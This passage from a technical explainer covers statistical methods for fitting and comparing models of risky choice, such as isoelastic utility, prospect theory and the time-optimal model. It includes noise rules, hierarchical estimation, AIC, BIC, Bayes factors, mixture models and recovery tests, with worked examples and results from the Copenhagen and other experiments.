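| 1 | 0.017 | 50.0% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.00007 | 50.0% | 50.3% |

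Comparing β between people with different values of η, or between two sessions in which η changes, is meaningless because β depends on the units of utility. At 1,000 points, one more point adds 1 unit of linear utility but only about a thousandth of a unit of logarithmic utility. If one person has linear utility and a β of 0.1, and another has logarithmic utility and a β of 200, most of the difference in β comes from converting between these units. Meder and colleagues gave every participant a separate β in each session to absorb such differences in scale.

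As with β and α in prospect theory, this makes η and β hard to estimate separately. Suppose a participant takes the narrow gamble in 75% of the trials with this pair. An η of 0.8 with a β of 39 fits this rate perfectly, but so does an η of 1 with a β of 64, or an η of 2 with a β of about 16,000. Finding the right combination requires pairs with other switching points.

Wilcox found the same trade-off in real choices. He fitted η and the equivalent of β separately for 53 people, who had each made 500 choices between gambles with prizes of up to £150. The logarithm of β rose almost linearly with η, with β about 69 times larger for each increase of 1 in η. Because β's units depend on η, the units alone would produce this line if everyone were equally sensitive to differences in money at amounts near £69.

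### When more caution predicts more risk-taking

The last column of the table shows a stranger problem. For the same β, the rule predicts that a person with an η of 2 chooses almost at random, even though they have a stronger preference than a less cautious person with an η of 1. The narrow gamble is worth 65 points more than the wide one at an η of 2, compared with 17 points more at an η of 1.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) prove in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that this happens with the isoelastic formula for every pair of gambles in which one suits less cautious people and the other suits more cautious people. In their example, a person chooses between a sure $5 and a gamble with a 90% chance of $1 and a 10% chance of $60. With a β of 1, the rule gives the following probabilities.

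| η | Chance of choosing the gamble |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |

A person with an η of 5 values the gamble at $1.03, but the model predicts that they will choose it over $5 almost half the time, because the utility function becomes so flat at high η that all differences in utility shrink towards zero.

The anomaly can also occur at moderate risk aversion. Apesteguia and Ballester show that it begins closer to the switching point as payoffs grow. It begins at an η of about 0.8 for the pair from the additive session, and at about 0.7 for the matching multiplicative pair (×1.446 or ×0.649 against ×1.184 or ×0.841). The time-optimal model's prediction of η = 1 is above both values.

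In practice, the harm depends mostly on whether the model lets β differ between people. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, estimated η for 253 Danes who had each made between 24 and 40 choices. When everyone was given the same β and tremble probability, all the estimates of η fell between −1 and 1, which was too low for people whose η was really above 1. When each person had their own noise parameters, the estimates spread out again and mostly agreed with those from better-behaved rules. The shared and individual noise parameters gave estimates of η that differed by more than 0.2 for 164 of the 253 people.

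Both Copenhagen studies let β vary between people, which avoids the most serious part of this problem. A shared β would have made a test of whether η is 0 or 1 very unreliable.

### Alternative noise rules

One remedy is Wilcox's contextual utility, which keeps the scale from collapsing by dividing Δ by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes in the pair. The idea comes from research on perception, where listeners confuse tones more often when the experiment covers a wider range of them. For the additive pair, the advantage of the wide gamble becomes 0.046 at η = 0, −0.024 at η = 1 and −0.093 at η = 2. These values are similar in size and fall as η rises, as they should, so one β can be used for everyone. Contextual utility works for this pair but can fail when a pair has more than three different outcomes.

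Another approach is to convert each gamble into its certainty equivalent and compare the two in money. This solves the problem of units but does not always remove the anomaly. For a choice between even chances of 4,500 or 50 and even chances of 2,500 or 1,000, Keffert and Schweizer found that the predicted probability of choosing the safer gamble starts to fall once η exceeds 1.67.

Apesteguia and Ballester prefer to put the noise into η itself. In their random parameter model, a person's η varies a little from choice to choice, and the person always picks the gamble that is better at that η. The probability of choosing the wide gamble depends only on how far the person's usual η is from the switching point, so it can only fall as their usual η rises. This model needs a tremble, because no value of η can explain choosing a dominated gamble. It is also harder to extend to models with several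 parameters.

The two approaches gave different results for the Danish data. Using one set of parameters for the whole sample, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated η at 0.66 with the standard rule and 0.75 with their own. For the most cautious participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

Keffert and Schweizer think the critics sometimes ask too much. If two gambles share the same worst outcome, an extremely cautious person is almost indifferent between them, so a probability near 50% is reasonable. This defence doesn't cover the Copenhagen pairs, however. Keffert and Schweizer show that under isoelastic utility, when two gambles have the same two probabilities, the preference for the safer one, measured in money, grows with η. They propose a rule based on that measure, the amount one would have to add to the worse gamble to make it as good as the better one. When each person had their own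 noise parameters, this rule fitted best for 104 people, the random parameter model for 102 and the ordinary logistic rule for 99, counting ties, so none was clearly superior.

### How much the noise rule matters

Wilcox used the choices of Hey and Orme's 80 participants to compare how much the noise rule and the utility model affect the fit. He paired several noise rules with both expected utility and a version of it that uses rank-dependent probability weights. He scored each pair by its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed choices, so a higher score is better. The figures below leave out one noise rule that did very badly.

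| Change | Largest gain on the choices used for fitting | Largest gain on new choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better utility model | at least 107 | 21 |
| Better noise rule | 51 | 113 |

The noise rule mattered about five times as much as the utility model for predicting new choices, though it seemed to make little difference on the choices used for fitting. The new choices were hard to predict because the gambles had different prizes. People took the safer option in 76% of the choices used for fitting but in only 38% of the new ones.

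The score of any model of risky choice therefore depends partly on its noise rule. Using the same rule for every model, as Meder and colleagues did, is fairer than using different ones, but the rule may still suit some models better than others.

### From choices to estimates

The likelihood of a whole record of choices is the product of the probabilities a model gives to each choice. The invented participant from the beginning chose right, right, left and left. Linear utility with a β of 0.1 gives those choices probabilities of 0.79, 0.96, 0.85 and 0.84, so the likelihood is about 0.53. Logarithmic utility with a β of 200 gives three of the choices probabilities close to 1, but it gives the third, on which the two functions disagree, a probability of only 0.11, so the likelihood is also about 0.11.

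Even for these four choices, the comparison depends on β. If β falls to 50, the likelihood under logarithmic utility rises to 0.33, because the third choice is then a plausible mistake. The usual method, maximum likelihood, searches for the combination of parameters with the highest likelihood. Bayesian estimation, which both Copenhagen teams used, starts with a prior, a distribution of the values that seem possible before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood. The resulting posterior shows how plausible each value is given the data.

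### Separate, pooled and hierarchical estimates

A researcher can estimate each person's parameters from that person's choices alone. This allows for differences between people, but a few careless or unusual choices can produce an extreme estimate. Pooling everyone's choices gives a very precise estimate, but it may not describe any individual.

A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that the individual values come from a group distribution, and estimates that distribution together with the individuals. Each person's estimate then moves towards the group mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. If both the individual values and the errors follow normal distributions,

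shrunken estimate = k × own estimate + (1 − k) × group mean,

k = s² / (s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the true values in the group and e is the standard error of the person's own estimate.

Suppose the group has a mean η of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Anna's choices alone give an η of 1.6 with a standard error of 0.4. Her k is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36, so her shrunken estimate is 0.36 × 1.6 + 0.64 × 0.8 ≈ 1.09. Bo's choices also give an η of 1.6, but he chose more consistently, so his standard error is only 0.1. His k is 0.9, so his estimate shrinks only slightly, to 1.52.

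Shrinkage reduces error on average, because extreme estimates are partly due to luck. But if Anna's η really is 1.6, shrinkage makes her look more typical than she is. It can also create differences between sessions. Suppose the group means are 0 in the additive session and 1 in the multiplicative one, and a participant's own estimate is 0.9 in both. With a k of 0.36, the shrunken estimates are 0.32 and 0.96, an apparent increase of 0.64 even though the participant's own estimates were the same. Ordinary t-tests on shrunken estimates can therefore exaggerate how uniformly people changed.

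Skjold and colleagues compared all three methods on their own data. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another, favoured the hierarchical version over full pooling by about 10^121 and over separate estimates by about 10^158. Separate estimates did worst even though people clearly differ, probably because without a group distribution the model has to allow a very wide range of values for each person, which Bayes factors penalise.

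The evidence from prospect theory also mostly favours hierarchical estimation. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* reports that it gives significantly more reliable estimates for individuals. *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation* compared hierarchical estimates with separate estimates for each person, using choices the same people made at two points in time. Which method did better depended on the measure of how stable the parameters were or how well they predicted choices.

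### Loss aversion without λ

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, introduced a hierarchical Bayesian method as an alternative to fitting each person by maximum likelihood. They tested it on choices simulated with known parameters and on real choices. They found that prospect theory can produce loss aversion without λ unless the researcher constrains the parameters.

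Suppose a person's value function has a λ of 1, an exponent of 0.7 for gains and an exponent of 0.9 for losses. A gain of 200 kroner is worth 200^0.7 ≈ 41, and a loss of 200 kroner counts as 200^0.9 ≈ 118. The loss weighs 2.9 times as much as the gain, although a λ of 1 on its own would weight the two equally.

This ratio equals x^0.2, so it rises with the stakes, but only from 2.5 to 3.4 between 107 and 428 kroner, the smallest and largest non-zero changes in Meder and colleagues' additive session. With noisy choices, that is hard to distinguish from equal exponents and a λ of about 2.9. Meder and colleagues fitted separate exponents for gains and losses, so their estimates of λ are difficult to interpret on their own. This matters less for predicting choices, because parameter combinations that are hard to tell apart also predict nearly the same choices. Using one exponent for both gains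 and losses removes the ambiguity, but the model then can't describe people whose value function curves differently for losses.

Estimating λ is difficult in other experimental designs too. Walasek and Stewart conclude that an individual's λ cannot be estimated accurately from the common task in which people accept or reject even-chance gambles (*You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual’s Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*).

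### Signs that the estimation has failed

An estimate at the edge of the allowed range usually means that the data don't determine the parameter, or that the range is too narrow. For example, with logarithmic utility and an upper limit of 30 on β, the model can't give more than a 63% probability of choosing the narrow gamble in the additive pair, however consistently a person chooses it. The gambles also limit which values of η the choices can identify. The switching points in the Danish experiment ran from −1.84 to 2.21, and Keffert and Schweizer advise caution about any η outside that range, because only the formula determines it. Fourteen participants behaved as if their η was above or below every switching point they had faced.

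Some participants' choices don't fit any sensible parameter value. Three of the Danish participants always chose the safer gamble and also took the smaller of two sure amounts. The best fit came from assuming that they were risk-seeking without limit and always chose the option they preferred less.

Strong correlations between parameters are another warning. If the plausible combinations of β and η form a long, thin ridge, each parameter is uncertain even when the model predicts the choices well. Reporting one number for each parameter hides this uncertainty. The likelihood can also have two peaks. For one participant, the rule based on certainty equivalents gave a peak near η = 1 and a slightly higher peak at η = 3.23. Most of this person's choices implied an η above 1.16, and the rest implied an η between 0.15 and 0.65. The higher peak seems to come mostly from the anomaly in the noise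 rule.

Bayesian estimates need a further check because the computer usually can't calculate the posterior directly. Instead, it runs chains, random walks that visit parameter values in proportion to their plausibility. Several chains with different starting points should end up covering the same values. The R-hat statistic compares variation between chains with variation within them and is close to 1 when they agree. Both Copenhagen teams required an R-hat between 1 and 1.01 and also inspected plots of the chains.

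Chains can agree perfectly without being informative about the person, since they may all be reproducing the prior. A recovery test is a better safeguard. Skjold and colleagues simulated people with values of η from −0.5 to 1.5 making 160 choices per session, and the analysis recovered those values accurately. A recovery test for prospect theory has to cover many combinations of parameters. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* points out that some values are easier to recover than others, and that how well one parameter can be recovered depends on the rest.

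## Scoring the models and testing the score

After fitting the three models to one person's choices, a researcher can compare their likelihoods, which are tiny. Someone who completed both of Meder and colleagues' sessions made 624 choices, and choosing by coin toss would produce any particular sequence of that length with a probability of about 10^−188. The log-likelihood is easier to work with, at 624 × ln 0.5 ≈ −432.5 for the coin toss and 0 for a model that correctly predicts every choice with certainty.

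Suppose a participant's choices give the following fits. The strict time-optimal model fixes η in both sessions, so the researcher estimates only a β for each.

| Model | Estimated parameters | Log-likelihood | Typical probability of a choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict time-optimal | two β | −380 | 54.4% |
| Isoelastic | η, two β | −378 | 54.6% |
| Prospect theory | two α, λ, two β | −372 | 55.1% |

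Prospect theory fits this record best. With each model's best-fitting parameters, the record is about 3,000 times more probable under prospect theory than under the time-optimal model.

But a flexible model can fit better even when it is wrong. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* gives the extreme example of a model whose parameters are the choices themselves, which fits perfectly but predicts nothing. If someone has linear utility in both sessions, prospect theory matches the true model when α and λ are 1, but adjusting them to chance patterns in the person's mistakes usually improves the fit slightly. With many choices, each unnecessary parameter raises the maximum log-likelihood by about half a point on average.

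### AIC and BIC

The two most common corrections are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a model with k parameters, log-likelihood LL and T choices,

AIC = −2 LL + 2k,

BIC = −2 LL + k ln T.

Lower scores are better.

| Model | −2 LL | AIC | BIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict time-optimal | 760 | 764 | 772.9 |
| Isoelastic | 756 | 762 | 775.3 |
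| Prospect theory | 744 | 754 | 776.2 |

AIC ranks prospect theory first and BIC ranks it last because the penalty per parameter is 2 under AIC but ln 624 ≈ 6.4 under BIC. Prospect theory has three more parameters than the time-optimal model and lowers −2 LL by 16. This reduction exceeds the added penalty of 6 under AIC but not the added penalty of 19.3 under BIC.

The disagreement between AIC and BIC looks even larger when a researcher converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%, as the software package *dynConfiR* does for each participant. Prospect theory's weight is then 98% with AIC and 13% with BIC.

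AIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict new choices of the same kind. Fitting each parameter inflates the log-likelihood of the old choices by about half a point, and errors in its estimated value lower the log-likelihood of new choices by about another half point. AIC therefore subtracts one point per parameter from the log-likelihood and multiplies the result by −2. For 624 new choices by the invented participant, the expected log-likelihoods are −382, −381 and −377. The highest, −377, belongs to prospect theory, so it should still predict best.

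BIC has a different purpose. It approximates a quantity called the marginal likelihood.

### How a wide prior lowers the marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the choices under a model before anyone has estimated its parameters. A researcher calculates it by averaging the likelihood over all the parameter values, weighting each value by its prior probability. A Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods.

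Suppose the likelihood of a person's choices in the multiplicative session is L for every η from 0.9 to 1.1 and zero for any other η. One model fixes η at 1. Three others allow a range of values, all equally probable beforehand.

| Prior for η | Part of the prior that fits | Marginal likelihood | Bayes factor in favour of η = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| exactly 1 | all | L | – |
| 0 to 2 | 10% | 0.1 L | 10 |
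| −2.5 to 2.5 | 4% | 0.04 L | 25 |
| −4 to 5 | 2.2% | 0.022 L | 45 |

The four models have the same best fit, but a wider prior puts more of its probability on values that don't fit, which lowers the model's marginal likelihood. If only values from 0.4 to 0.6 had fit the choices, the model with η = 1 would have a marginal likelihood of 0, and any of the others would score higher. A precise prediction therefore raises a model's score a lot if it is right and lowers it a lot if it is wrong.

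The Copenhagen teams used the last two ranges in the table for the group's mean η, in 2021 and 2026 respectively. In a hierarchical model, the penalty for such a wide range applies mostly once to the whole group, because after the first few people's choices have shown roughly where the group lies, the model predicts that the next person's η will be nearby.

The example also shows where BIC's penalty comes from. With four times as many choices, the plausible range for η would be about half as wide, so only half as much of the prior would fit the choices. In general, the share of the prior that fits shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and −2 ln(1/√T) = ln T, which is BIC's penalty for one parameter.

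BIC scores can be turned back into approximate Bayes factors. For the invented participant, the time-optimal model has a Bayes factor of about 5 over prospect theory and 3.4 over isoelastic utility. Meder and colleagues use the standard labels of moderate evidence for Bayes factors from 3 to 10, strong for 10 to 30 and extreme for those above 100. If two models were considered equally probable beforehand, a Bayes factor of 10 raises the probability of the better one to 91%.

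Prospect theory predicts the participant's next choices best but still loses on the marginal likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each choice, given only the choices before it. At the start, a flexible model can make only vague predictions about a new person, and these count as much as the later ones. AIC instead assesses predictions made after the model has learned the person's parameters.

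Counting parameters is also hard in a hierarchical model. Meder and colleagues let each person's η vary around 0 and 1 instead of using the strict time-optimal model. Each person therefore has four parameters, one more than in the isoelastic model, but the group distribution restricts two of them. Neither formula specifies how much a restricted parameter should count. The marginal likelihood accounts for the restriction automatically.

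### One model for everyone, or one for each person

The simplest way to combine Bayes factors from several people is to multiply them. *VBA*, a 2014 paper on the software that Meder and colleagues used for their group results, points out that this assumes everyone follows the same model. Suppose the Bayes factor is 3 in favour of model A for each of 17 people, and 10 billion in favour of model B for one other person. Multiplying the 17 factors gives about 129 million, so the group result favours B by a factor of about 77, even though the choices of 17 of the 18 people favour A.

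Multiplying people's Bayes factors also produces enormous numbers from modest evidence. If each of 58 people has a Bayes factor of only 3, the group's Bayes factor is about 5 × 10^27.

A latent mixture model avoids the assumption by letting different people follow different models. Both Copenhagen teams used one. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig also used one, in *Nonlinear decision weights or moment-based preferences*, to compare other models of risky choice.

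1. The researcher combines the three models and their priors into one larger model. Each person has an indicator, z, which is 1, 2 or 3 depending on which model produces that person's choices in both sessions.
2. Before seeing the data, the researcher gives each value of z a probability of one third.
3. The computer runs its chains through the possible values of the indicators as well as the parameters.
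4. For each person, the researcher counts how often z pointed to each model. These shares are the probabilities that the person follows each model.

Meder and colleagues ran four chains of 10,000 steps for this analysis. If a participant's indicator selected the time-optimal model in 30,000 of the 40,000 steps, isoelastic utility in 8,000 and prospect theory in 2,000, the shares would be 75%, 20% and 5%. Because the models started with equal probabilities, the ratio of two shares is a Bayes factor, here 15 for the time-optimal model over prospect theory. The 75% share is the probability that the time-optimal model produced all of the participant's choices, provided that one of the three models did. It is not the proportion of choices in which the participant maximised growth.

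Very small shares are unreliable, because if the chains visit a model only twice, a few more visits would change its Bayes factor severalfold. Chains can also get stuck on one model because the parameters of another have drifted to values that fit the person's choices poorly. The researcher therefore needs to check that z moves freely between models.

### Which model is the most common?

The shares for one model add up to the expected number of people who follow it, and dividing that sum by the size of the group gives the model's frequency, as *Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies* explains. But the frequency in a small sample can differ a lot from the frequency in the population. In 2009 Klaas Stephan and colleagues introduced the exceedance probability, the probability that a model is more common in the population than every other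 model in the comparison.

Suppose there are only two models, A and B, and the choices of 18 people show with certainty that 13 follow A and 5 follow B. If all population frequencies were equally plausible beforehand, the estimated frequency of A is 70%, and the probability that A is more common than B is 97%.

That seems high for 18 people. If both models were equally common, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 10% of the time. The exceedance probability ignores this possibility, because it assumes from the start that the frequencies differ. *Bayesian model selection for group studies* (2014), by Rigoux and colleagues, therefore introduced the Bayesian omnibus risk (BOR), the probability that all the models are equally common and the differences are due to chance. The MBB team's guide of the same name, which accompanies the software, uses it to calculate the protected exceedance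 probability for K models:

protected exceedance probability = (1 − BOR) × exceedance probability + BOR / K.

In the example, the BOR is 38% if equal and unequal frequencies were equally probable beforehand. The protected exceedance probability is then 0.62 × 0.97 + 0.38 / 2 ≈ 79%.

A model's protected exceedance probability can be close to 100% even when many people follow a different model. If 600 people out of 1,000 followed model A and the other 400 followed model B, it would be practically certain that A was the more common model.

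### Predicting choices that the fit did not use

Cross-validation tests directly for overfitting. The researcher sets aside some of a person's choices, fits each model to the rest and scores its predictions of the choices set aside. Repeating this with different subsets gives a score for every choice. The score needs no added penalty for parameters, because fitting chance patterns in some choices won't help predict others.

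The result depends on which choices the researcher sets aside for testing. Meder and colleagues showed each of their 144 main pairs twice per session. If the researcher sets aside trials at random, most of the pairs in them also appear among the choices used for fitting. A model can then score well because it describes the person's reactions to those particular pairs. Setting aside both copies of a pair is a harder test. Testing on new gambles can change the outcome considerably, as it did for Wilcox, who found that the noise rule became far more important.

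A researcher could even set aside the entire multiplicative session. The isoelastic model would have to predict those choices with the η from the additive session, while the time-optimal model would use η = 1. This would test the point on which the models disagree. However, the time-optimal model changes its units of utility between sessions, so the researcher couldn't reuse the β from the additive session and would need either some multiplicative choices to estimate a new one or a noise rule that compares the gambles in money.

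None of these measures is correct for every purpose, because they answer different questions.

| Measure | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| AIC | Which fitted model would best predict more choices of the same kind? |
| Bayes factor | How many times more probable are the choices under one model and its priors than under another? |
| BIC | Roughly the same as the Bayes factor, with a standard weak prior |
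| Share in a mixture | How probable is it that this person follows this model and not another on the list? |
| Protected exceedance probability | How probable is it that this model is the most common in the population? |
| Cross-validation | Which model best predicts the kind of choices that were set aside? |

A financial adviser who wants to predict a client's next decision has reason to prefer AIC or cross-validation. Finding out whether people adapt to wealth dynamics requires the mixture and the exceedance probability, along with evidence that the method can distinguish between the models.

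### Can the analysis find the right parameters?

In a parameter recovery test, the researcher compares the parameter estimates for simulated people with the true values used to simulate them. Many studies summarise the result as a correlation. *Statistical learning shapes pain perception and prediction independently of external cues*, for example, calls a parameter's recovery poor if the correlation is below 0.5 and excellent if above 0.9.

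A test of the time-optimal model needs estimates of η that are close to the true values, not just highly correlated with them. If every estimate were exactly half the true value, the correlation would be perfect, but growth maximisers would seem to have an η of 0.5 instead of 1 in the multiplicative session. Wilson and Collins recommend plotting the estimates against the true values, which would reveal such a bias. They also suggest checking whether the estimates of different parameters are correlated with each other when the true values are not. If they are, a change in one parameter can compensate for a change in the other, as often happens with η and β.

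The simulated people must include some who contradict the favoured model, because an analysis that always found an increase of 1 in η would perfectly recover people whose η went from 0 to 1. Skjold and colleagues simulated such people, but also included people whose η was the same in both sessions.

Even good recovery shows only the best case, because the simulated people follow the model by construction, whereas real people may not follow it at all.

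### Can it find the right model?

In model recovery, the researcher simulates people from each model, scores all the models on each person's choices and counts how often each model scores best. These counts form a confusion table. The example below uses invented counts for 100 simulated people per model.

| True model | Time-optimal wins | Isoelastic wins | Prospect theory wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
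| Time-optimal | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Isoelastic | 15 | 75 | 10 |
| Prospect theory | 25 | 15 | 60 |

The analysis correctly identifies 90% of the people who follow the time-optimal model but only 60% of those who follow prospect theory. A win for prospect theory is still more trustworthy, because 60 of its 74 wins (81%) are correct, compared with 90 of the time-optimal model's 130 (69%). A strong penalty for extra parameters often produces this pattern, since the simpler model also wins when the choices are too noisy to show that the more complex one is needed.

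Wilson and Collins found an extreme case with five models of how people choose between slot machines. When the simplest model, random button-pressing, had produced the choices, their analysis always identified it. But when the analysis selected that model, the probability that it had produced the choices was only 54%. The analysis identified the most complex model only 30% of the time, but when it selected that model, it was right 97% of the time.

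These percentages assume that the models are equally common. If half the population followed prospect theory and a quarter followed each of the others, a time-optimal win in the invented table would be right only 58% of the time.

The table also depends on how consistently the simulated people choose. In Wilson and Collins's example, the models became much easier to distinguish when the simulated people chose more consistently. A researcher should therefore simulate people with values of β similar to those of the real participants. If the analysis still confuses the models, a different penalty may work better, and the simulations can show whether AIC or BIC makes fewer mistakes for that experiment.

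Meder and colleagues simulated 27 people, nine for each model. The probabilities in the mixture were clearly highest for the right model. The only visible uncertainty was for two of the nine isoelastic people, for whom the other models had probabilities of about 5%. This is good evidence that the method can work, but nine people per model is a small sample. An analysis that recognised a model only 72% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all nine right. By comparison, *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities*, a study of how people choose when they are unsure of their own estimates, simulated 200 people per model.

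### Does the winner behave like the participants?

A model can rank first just because the other models predict choices even more poorly. In the invented example at the start, all three models assign a probability of about 55% to a typical choice, which is barely better than a coin toss.

This figure doesn't show whether the models are bad or the person is inconsistent, but repeated pairs can help. Someone who takes their preferred gamble 80% of the time makes the same choice twice in only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of repeated pairs. If a participant repeats 68% of their choices, and their preferences are about equally strong in all pairs, then even a perfect model could predict only about 80% of them. If a participant repeats 95% of their choices, a model with a typical probability of 55% has clearly failed.

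Wilson and Collins recommend simulating new choices from the fitted model and analysing them in the same way as the real ones. In their example, a learner has to notice that the better of two options has become the worse one. A model that only repeats earlier choices fits the learner's choices better than its rival by every measure, because learners also repeat themselves a lot. But simulated learners that follow this model ignore rewards and never learn to switch.

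For the Copenhagen experiments, the most obvious pattern to reproduce is the share of narrow gambles in each session. A more demanding check is whether a model reproduces the effect of participants' balances on their choices. Under additive dynamics, someone with an η of 1 takes the wide gamble more often as their balance grows, but a growth maximiser does not. If Skjold and colleagues' participants became bolder after winning, simulations from the strict time-optimal model would not reproduce this, even if the model had the best score. This check isn't possible with the 2021 experiment, because participants did not see the outcomes of their gambles and the analysis kept each person's wealth constant during the choices.

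### Reruns with other priors

A wide prior lowers the marginal likelihood, so the choice of priors can accidentally decide a close comparison. If participants' choices determine a parameter well, doubling its prior range halves the marginal likelihood. Doing this for three of prospect theory's parameters divides it by eight, which would turn a Bayes factor of 5 against the theory into one of 40. A Bayes factor of 10^30 would remain decisive after any reasonable change to the priors.

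The remedy is to repeat the analysis with several plausible priors, both narrower and wider, and report all the results. Decades of research on prospect theory suggest that a typical λ of 2 is more probable than one of 5, so a prior based on earlier studies would be fairer to the theory than a flat one.

Both Copenhagen teams repeated their t-tests with wider priors on the size of the difference between sessions and reached the same conclusions. These priors are separate from the priors on η, α and λ in the mixture model, so the reruns don't show whether the model comparison is robust.

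### Why t-tests on hierarchical estimates can mislead

Both teams also took the hierarchical model's most probable value of η for each person and session and entered these values into a t-test. This two-step method is common, but it can make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

A t-test divides the average change by its standard error, which depends on how much the changes vary between people. Shrinkage doesn't alter the average change, but it multiplies the spread of the changes by k, the weight given to each person's own estimate, and so divides the t value by k.

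Suppose 20 people's own estimates rise by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The t value is 0.2 / (0.7 / √20) ≈ 1.3, which is no evidence of a change. Shrinking the estimates with a k of 0.36, as for Anna in the earlier example, reduces the standard deviation to 0.25 and raises the t value to 3.5. A researcher would normally report that as a clear effect, although the choices are the same. The t-test ignores the uncertainty that caused the shrinkage.

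Boehm, Marsman and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of avoiding shortcuts in applying cognitive models*, measured the problem in simulated experiments with two groups. They varied the number of people per group and the number of trials per person between 2 and 30, and simulated 200 data sets for each combination. When the groups did not really differ, a t-test should have found a difference about 5% of the time, but with many people and few trials, the two-step method found one up to six times as often. With more trials per person, the bias mostly disappeared.

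Separate estimates for each person lead to the opposite error. They vary too much because they contain noise as well as real differences between people, so real effects look smaller than they are. Boehm and colleagues recommend testing the difference inside the hierarchical model. If the software can't do this, a researcher can draw one random value from each person's posterior, which restores the variation that shrinkage removes, then calculate the group's mean and variance, repeat both steps many times and combine the results.

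The Copenhagen participants made many more choices per session than the people in the worst simulated cases, so the bias should be smaller. How much smaller depends on how precisely those choices determine η, which we can't tell from the number of trials alone. The Bayes factors from these t-tests are therefore probably too large. The mixture models avoid this problem because they use the choices directly. Skjold and colleagues' separate estimates for each person also show whether the change is visible without shrinkage.

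### Models outside the comparison

The shares in a mixture always add up to 100%, so some model has to come out ahead even if all of them are wrong. The result also depends on how the researcher divides up the possibilities. Suppose 8 of 18 people follow the time-optimal model and 10 follow prospect theory, making prospect theory the most common model. If the researcher includes two versions of prospect theory, with different value functions, and five people follow each, the time-optimal model becomes the most common even though nobody's behaviour has changed. *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies*, a study of how people perceive the direction of their own movement, avoids this effect of splitting a model by adding up the results for related models before comparing them.

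No such calculation can correct for a model that the researcher left out. A participant might find the multiplicative images harder to judge and so play more safely in that session, raising their η from 0.3 to 0.9, even though growth plays no part in their choices. If the other models all have fixed parameters, the time-optimal model will probably still receive most of this person's share, because only it allows η to change between sessions.

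## What comparisons on wider sets of gambles have found

Unlike the Copenhagen experiments, most comparisons of expected utility with prospect theory use gambles whose probabilities vary, so they can show what probability weighting adds. Results differ between studies, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of gambles.

### Fitting each person separately

Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, collected 200 choices from each of 80 people by presenting the same 100 pairs of gambles on two occasions. They used likelihood ratio tests to check whether the extra parameters of theories more general than expected utility improved the fit by more than chance would, and they ranked the models by AIC. For many people, several of the more general theories did not fit significantly better than expected utility.

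The gambles covered a wide range of prizes and probabilities, but the selection favoured the simpler model because it included no "trip wire" pairs. Harrison and Rutström use this term for questions, like Allais's, that are designed to expose a theory's failures. Two hundred noisy choices may also be too few to detect moderate probability weighting in one person. Still, Wilcox found that rank-dependent weights helped far less with new choices than with old ones, which suggests that the gain from them was small.

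### Two theories in one group

Harrison and Rutström tested whether people's choices reflected a mixture of expected utility theory and prospect theory. They gave 158 people at the University of Central Florida 60 pairs of gambles each, with final payments between $0 and $16. The outcomes were gains for 63 people, losses from an initial $15 for 58, and both gains and losses for 37. Expected utility theory accounted for 55% of the choices (95% confidence interval 41% to 69%) and prospect theory for 45%.

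These are shares of choices, not of people, because the model lets the same person follow expected utility in one choice and prospect theory in the next. The estimates for prospect theory changed a lot when they no longer had to fit every choice.

| Parameter | Prospect theory for all choices | Prospect theory within the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss aversion (λ) | 1.38 | 5.78 |
| Probability weighting (γ) | 0.91 | 0.68 |
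| Exponent for gains | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Exponent for losses | 0.72 | 0.31 |

When prospect theory was fitted on its own, people seemed only slightly loss averse and seemed to take probabilities almost at face value. In the mixture, the estimates were much closer to standard prospect theory. The λ of 5.78 exaggerates the change in loss aversion, however. Because the exponents for gains and losses differ, a loss of $8, the largest in the mixed gambles, counts only about three times as much as an equal gain. For the people who saw only losses, λ multiplies every value and so has the same effect as the sensitivity parameter β. Harrison and Rutström's choice rule has no β, so some of the apparent loss aversion may instead reflect how consistently these people chose.

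A conventional test between the two theories overwhelmingly favoured prospect theory, although the mixture model found about equal support for each. The same test only slightly favoured the mixture over prospect theory alone. The evidence for two processes therefore comes more from the mixture's estimates than from a clearly better fit.

In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010) assigned each person, rather than each choice, to a type. They ran three experiments with real gains and losses, two in Zurich with 179 and 118 participants and one in Beijing with 151. In all three, about 80% of participants distorted probabilities noticeably, and the other 20% behaved essentially as expected value maximisers. The model assigned people to one type or the other with probabilities close to 1.

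The weighting function in these studies has a second parameter, δ, which raises or lowers the whole curve:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) lists the published parameters of the types for two of the samples. These parameters imply the following certainty equivalents for gambles that pay either 100 or nothing.

| Sample and type | Share of people | 5% chance of 100 | 95% chance of 100 |
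| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zurich 2006, nearly linear weights | 22% | 5 | 94 |
| Zurich 2006, distorted weights | 78% | 16 | 73 |
| Beijing 2005, nearly linear weights | 20% | 7 | 93 |
| Beijing 2005, distorted weights | 80% | 9 | 44 |

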